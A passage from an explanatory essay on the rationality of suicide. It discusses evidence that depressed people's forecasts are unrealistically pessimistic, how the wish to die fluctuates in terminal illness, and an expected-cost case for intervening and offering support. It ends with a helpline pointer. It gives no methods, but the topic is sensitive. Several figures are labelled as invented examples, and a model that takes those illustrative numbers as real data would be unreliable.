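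The studies also leave out everyone who died at the first attempt. Those people may have had more persistent wishes to die, or they may have been less lucky. People who nearly died had usually acted within an hour, which is some evidence against the first explanation but cannot rule it out. Most of the studies also miss people who never went to hospital, and those who "did not die by suicide" include people who died of something else.

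### Forecasts made in depression

Battin's second and fourth conditions require a person to have a realistic idea of their future. In 1975 Brandt wrote that depression can "primitivize one's intellectual processes". He thought it led people to misjudge probabilities and focus on their present suffering rather than possible future goods.

Some psychologists have held nearly the opposite view, *depressive realism*, which says that most people see the world too favourably and depressed people see it as it is. If that were right, it would support Benatar's argument that optimism hides how bad our lives are, and a hopeless person's forecast might deserve more trust than a cheerful person's.

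We can settle whether depressed people's pessimism is accurate by comparing their forecasts with what happens. In *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) asked 153 people with widely varying levels of depression how likely each of 40 events was in the next 30 days. A month later, the participants reported which events had occurred. Those with more depressive symptoms tended to be unrealistically pessimistic. PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* reports a more recent study that also counts against depressive realism, the view that depressed people judge some things more accurately than non-depressed people do. Depressed people in that study could revise their beliefs after good news, but the more hopeful beliefs were easily reversed.

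Forecasts of feelings show a similar bias. *Affective forecasting dynamics as an early intervention target in depression* reviews evidence that people with depression expect less pleasure from future events than other people do, and that this bias is linked to how severe their symptoms are. This matters for a decision about dying because a person who cannot imagine enjoying anything next year will put a low value on that year, even if they would in fact enjoy much of it.

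People are better at predicting how they will feel the next day. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?* (Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2024), 94 adults with recent suicidal thoughts predicted each night, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strong those thoughts would be the following day. Their forecasts of the desire to die were too high on 37% of days, too low on 27% and exactly right on 35%, and the average error was small. Suicidal people therefore have some insight into their own minds.

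The researchers also looked at how people arrive at these forecasts. The model that fitted best was

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + w\,(y_t - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the forecast for day $t$, $y_t$ is what the person experienced that day, and $w$ is how far they adjust after an error. Suppose someone forecasts an 8, their desire to die drops to 4 and stays there, and $w$ is 0.25. Their next forecast will be 7, then 6.25, and after five days it will still be about 5. In this invented example, the person is already feeling better but goes on expecting to feel worse than they will.

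An error of a point or two when predicting tomorrow is not serious in itself. But a person deciding whether to die is in effect forecasting years or decades, and cannot check that forecast each night and correct it. Nobody can predict their own life that far ahead with much confidence, so a person who feels certain that their life will be unbearable probably knows less than they think.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this problem. David Gunnell and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2005 that, among nearly a million Swedish men who took intelligence tests at conscription, those with higher scores were less likely to die by suicide later. Education, income or health might explain the difference, since all three are related to test scores, and the tests do not measure whether someone's beliefs about their own future are true. The finding is therefore poor evidence that better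 reasoning leads an agent to prefer existence, and the opposite result would be equally poor evidence that it leads to a preference for death. An ideal agent also need not share human emotions, illnesses or fear of dying.

### What a diagnosis does and doesn't show

Some studies have found that over 90% of people who died by suicide had shown symptoms of depression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to be cautious about inferring from this that suicide is nearly always a product of illness and therefore irrational. Most people with depression never attempt suicide, so depression cannot be the whole explanation. A diagnosis also does not by itself remove the capacity to decide, so a depressed person may still make good decisions about their job, money and medical care.

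Some of the bleak beliefs of depressed people are true. Someone who feels isolated may be isolated, and someone who feels like a burden may have relatives who treat them as one. Calling such beliefs symptoms would be unfair to the person. But a true belief about the present can lead to a false one about the future. Isolation can end, and worn-out relatives may need help with caring. Needing care also does not mean that a person's family would be better off without them.

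A more fundamental objection from critics of psychiatry is that mental health professionals partly define some disorders by suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If wanting to die counts as a symptom of depression, people who want to die have at least one symptom of depression by definition. The claim that illness causes suicide would then be an untestable judgement that wanting to die is disordered, presented as a medical finding.

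This is a good objection to arguing from the diagnosis alone, but not to the other evidence, because researchers can time a crisis with a phone survey, or compare a forecast with what happened, without relying on a diagnosis. Strunk and colleagues measured how depressed their participants were, but they judged the forecasts by the events. The argument that most suicidal decisions fail Battin's conditions is therefore stronger if it relies on these findings instead of the diagnosis.

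### The wish to die in terminal illness

Philosophers most often think the conditions are met when someone is already dying. The patient usually knows a lot about the illness, has had time to think, and may have good reason to expect more suffering. There is also less time for things to improve. However, interviews with patients suggest that the wish to die often changes, which fits this picture less well than a lasting wish would.

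*A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* describes a Canadian study based on repeated interviews with 27 people with advanced cancer during their illness. Some thought of an earlier death as a hypothetical way out. Others felt despair when their physical or mental condition got worse. In the last weeks of life, some described a feeling of letting go. The same person's experience could change over time, so a doctor who asked only once might have misunderstood what the patient wanted.

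Hypothetical wishes are common. Many of the cancer patients interviewed for *Wishes to die at the end of life and subjective experience* belonged to a Swiss right-to-die organisation, but often stressed that they had joined only in case things became unbearable. One compared it to an emergency brake. Other patients in that study wanted to die soon and asked for help, so we can't assume every such wish is hypothetical.

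*The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die* found that a patient's wish to die may disappear when their situation improves and return when its causes do. One man had told his wife that life was not worth continuing if his constant, severe pain did not go away. He wanted to live without the pain but would rather have died than go on with it, and this conditional preference may have been quite stable. His wish to die could come and go with the pain even if that preference stayed the same, so a wish that comes and goes is not necessarily irrational. However, better pain relief could remove the reason for it.

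These interviews show how wishes change but not how often. *The Wish to Hasten Death Is Distinct* gives estimates ranging from 2% to 28% for patients with advanced cancer who wish to hasten death, and from 2.5% to 10% for those who want medical help to die. *Prevalence of Ethical Issues in Patients with Advanced Cancer* applied a test closer to Battin's. The patients' doctors and nurses recorded a wish only if the patient had argued for it reflectively and repeatedly, and left out wishes that arose in a crisis or from major depression. They recorded few such wishes. This is what we would expect if some decisions near the end of life meet the conditions for a rational choice and many passing wishes do not.

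### Why intervene if suicide could be rational?

Wrongly allowing a death is much worse than wrongly delaying one, and we can work out how much this matters. Let $q$ be the probability that a person's decision meets all the conditions, $c$ the cost of delaying someone whose decision does meet them, and $L$ the loss if someone dies whose decision does not. Intervening has the lower expected cost if

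$$(1-q)\,L > q\,c$$

If $L$ is 100 and $c$ is 5, intervening is better unless $q$ is above about 95%. These numbers are invented, but $L$ is normally far larger than $c$, because death is irreversible and takes away every good the person might still have had. After a delay, people can still learn more about the person's situation and try to change it. Evidence about crises also suggests that $q$ is usually well below 95%, so intervening is usually better even if some suicides are rational.

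The cost $c$ depends on the intervention. It is very small for listening to someone, urging them to wait or helping them to see a doctor, all of which respect their ability to reason. Holding a person in hospital against their will is harder to justify and can damage their trust in the people trying to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that more coercive measures require a more serious danger. It also notes that clinicians cannot predict suicide accurately. Among 1,000 people treated for self-harm, about 16 would die by suicide within a year. A hypothetical test that correctly flagged 80% of those people and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else would flag about 13 of the 16 and 197 others. Detaining everyone flagged would therefore hold about 15 people who were not going to die by suicide for each one who was, so it makes more sense to offer good support to all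 1,000.

Support after a suicide attempt seems to help. In *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, Ghanbari, Malakouti and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on measures such as phone calls, letters and regular contact with a case worker, and concluded that social support and follow-up can significantly reduce further attempts. *Effectiveness of a Flexible and Continuous Case Management Program for Suicide Attempters*, a South Korean study, reports that 3.7% of the whole sample died by suicide during the study, compared with 7.35% of those without a case manager. Part of that gap may exist because people who accept support differ from those who go without it.

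The person in the crisis faces the same uncertainty as everyone else, with the added difficulty that they must judge their own thinking while it may be distorted. Feeling certain doesn't help much. Suppose that 5% of people in a crisis really have a future that nothing could make worth living, and that 95% of them feel sure of it. Suppose that 60% of the others feel just as sure, wrongly. Then of all the people who feel sure, only about 8% are right:

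$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.60} \approx 0.08$$

Nobody knows the true figures, but the feeling can't be strong evidence if it is common among people who later recover. A person who reasons well and knows this about crises has a reason to distrust their own certainty, put off any decision and let somebody else help them through the next few hours. Anyone having these thoughts now can talk to someone for free through Find A Helpline, and should call emergency services if they are in immediate danger.
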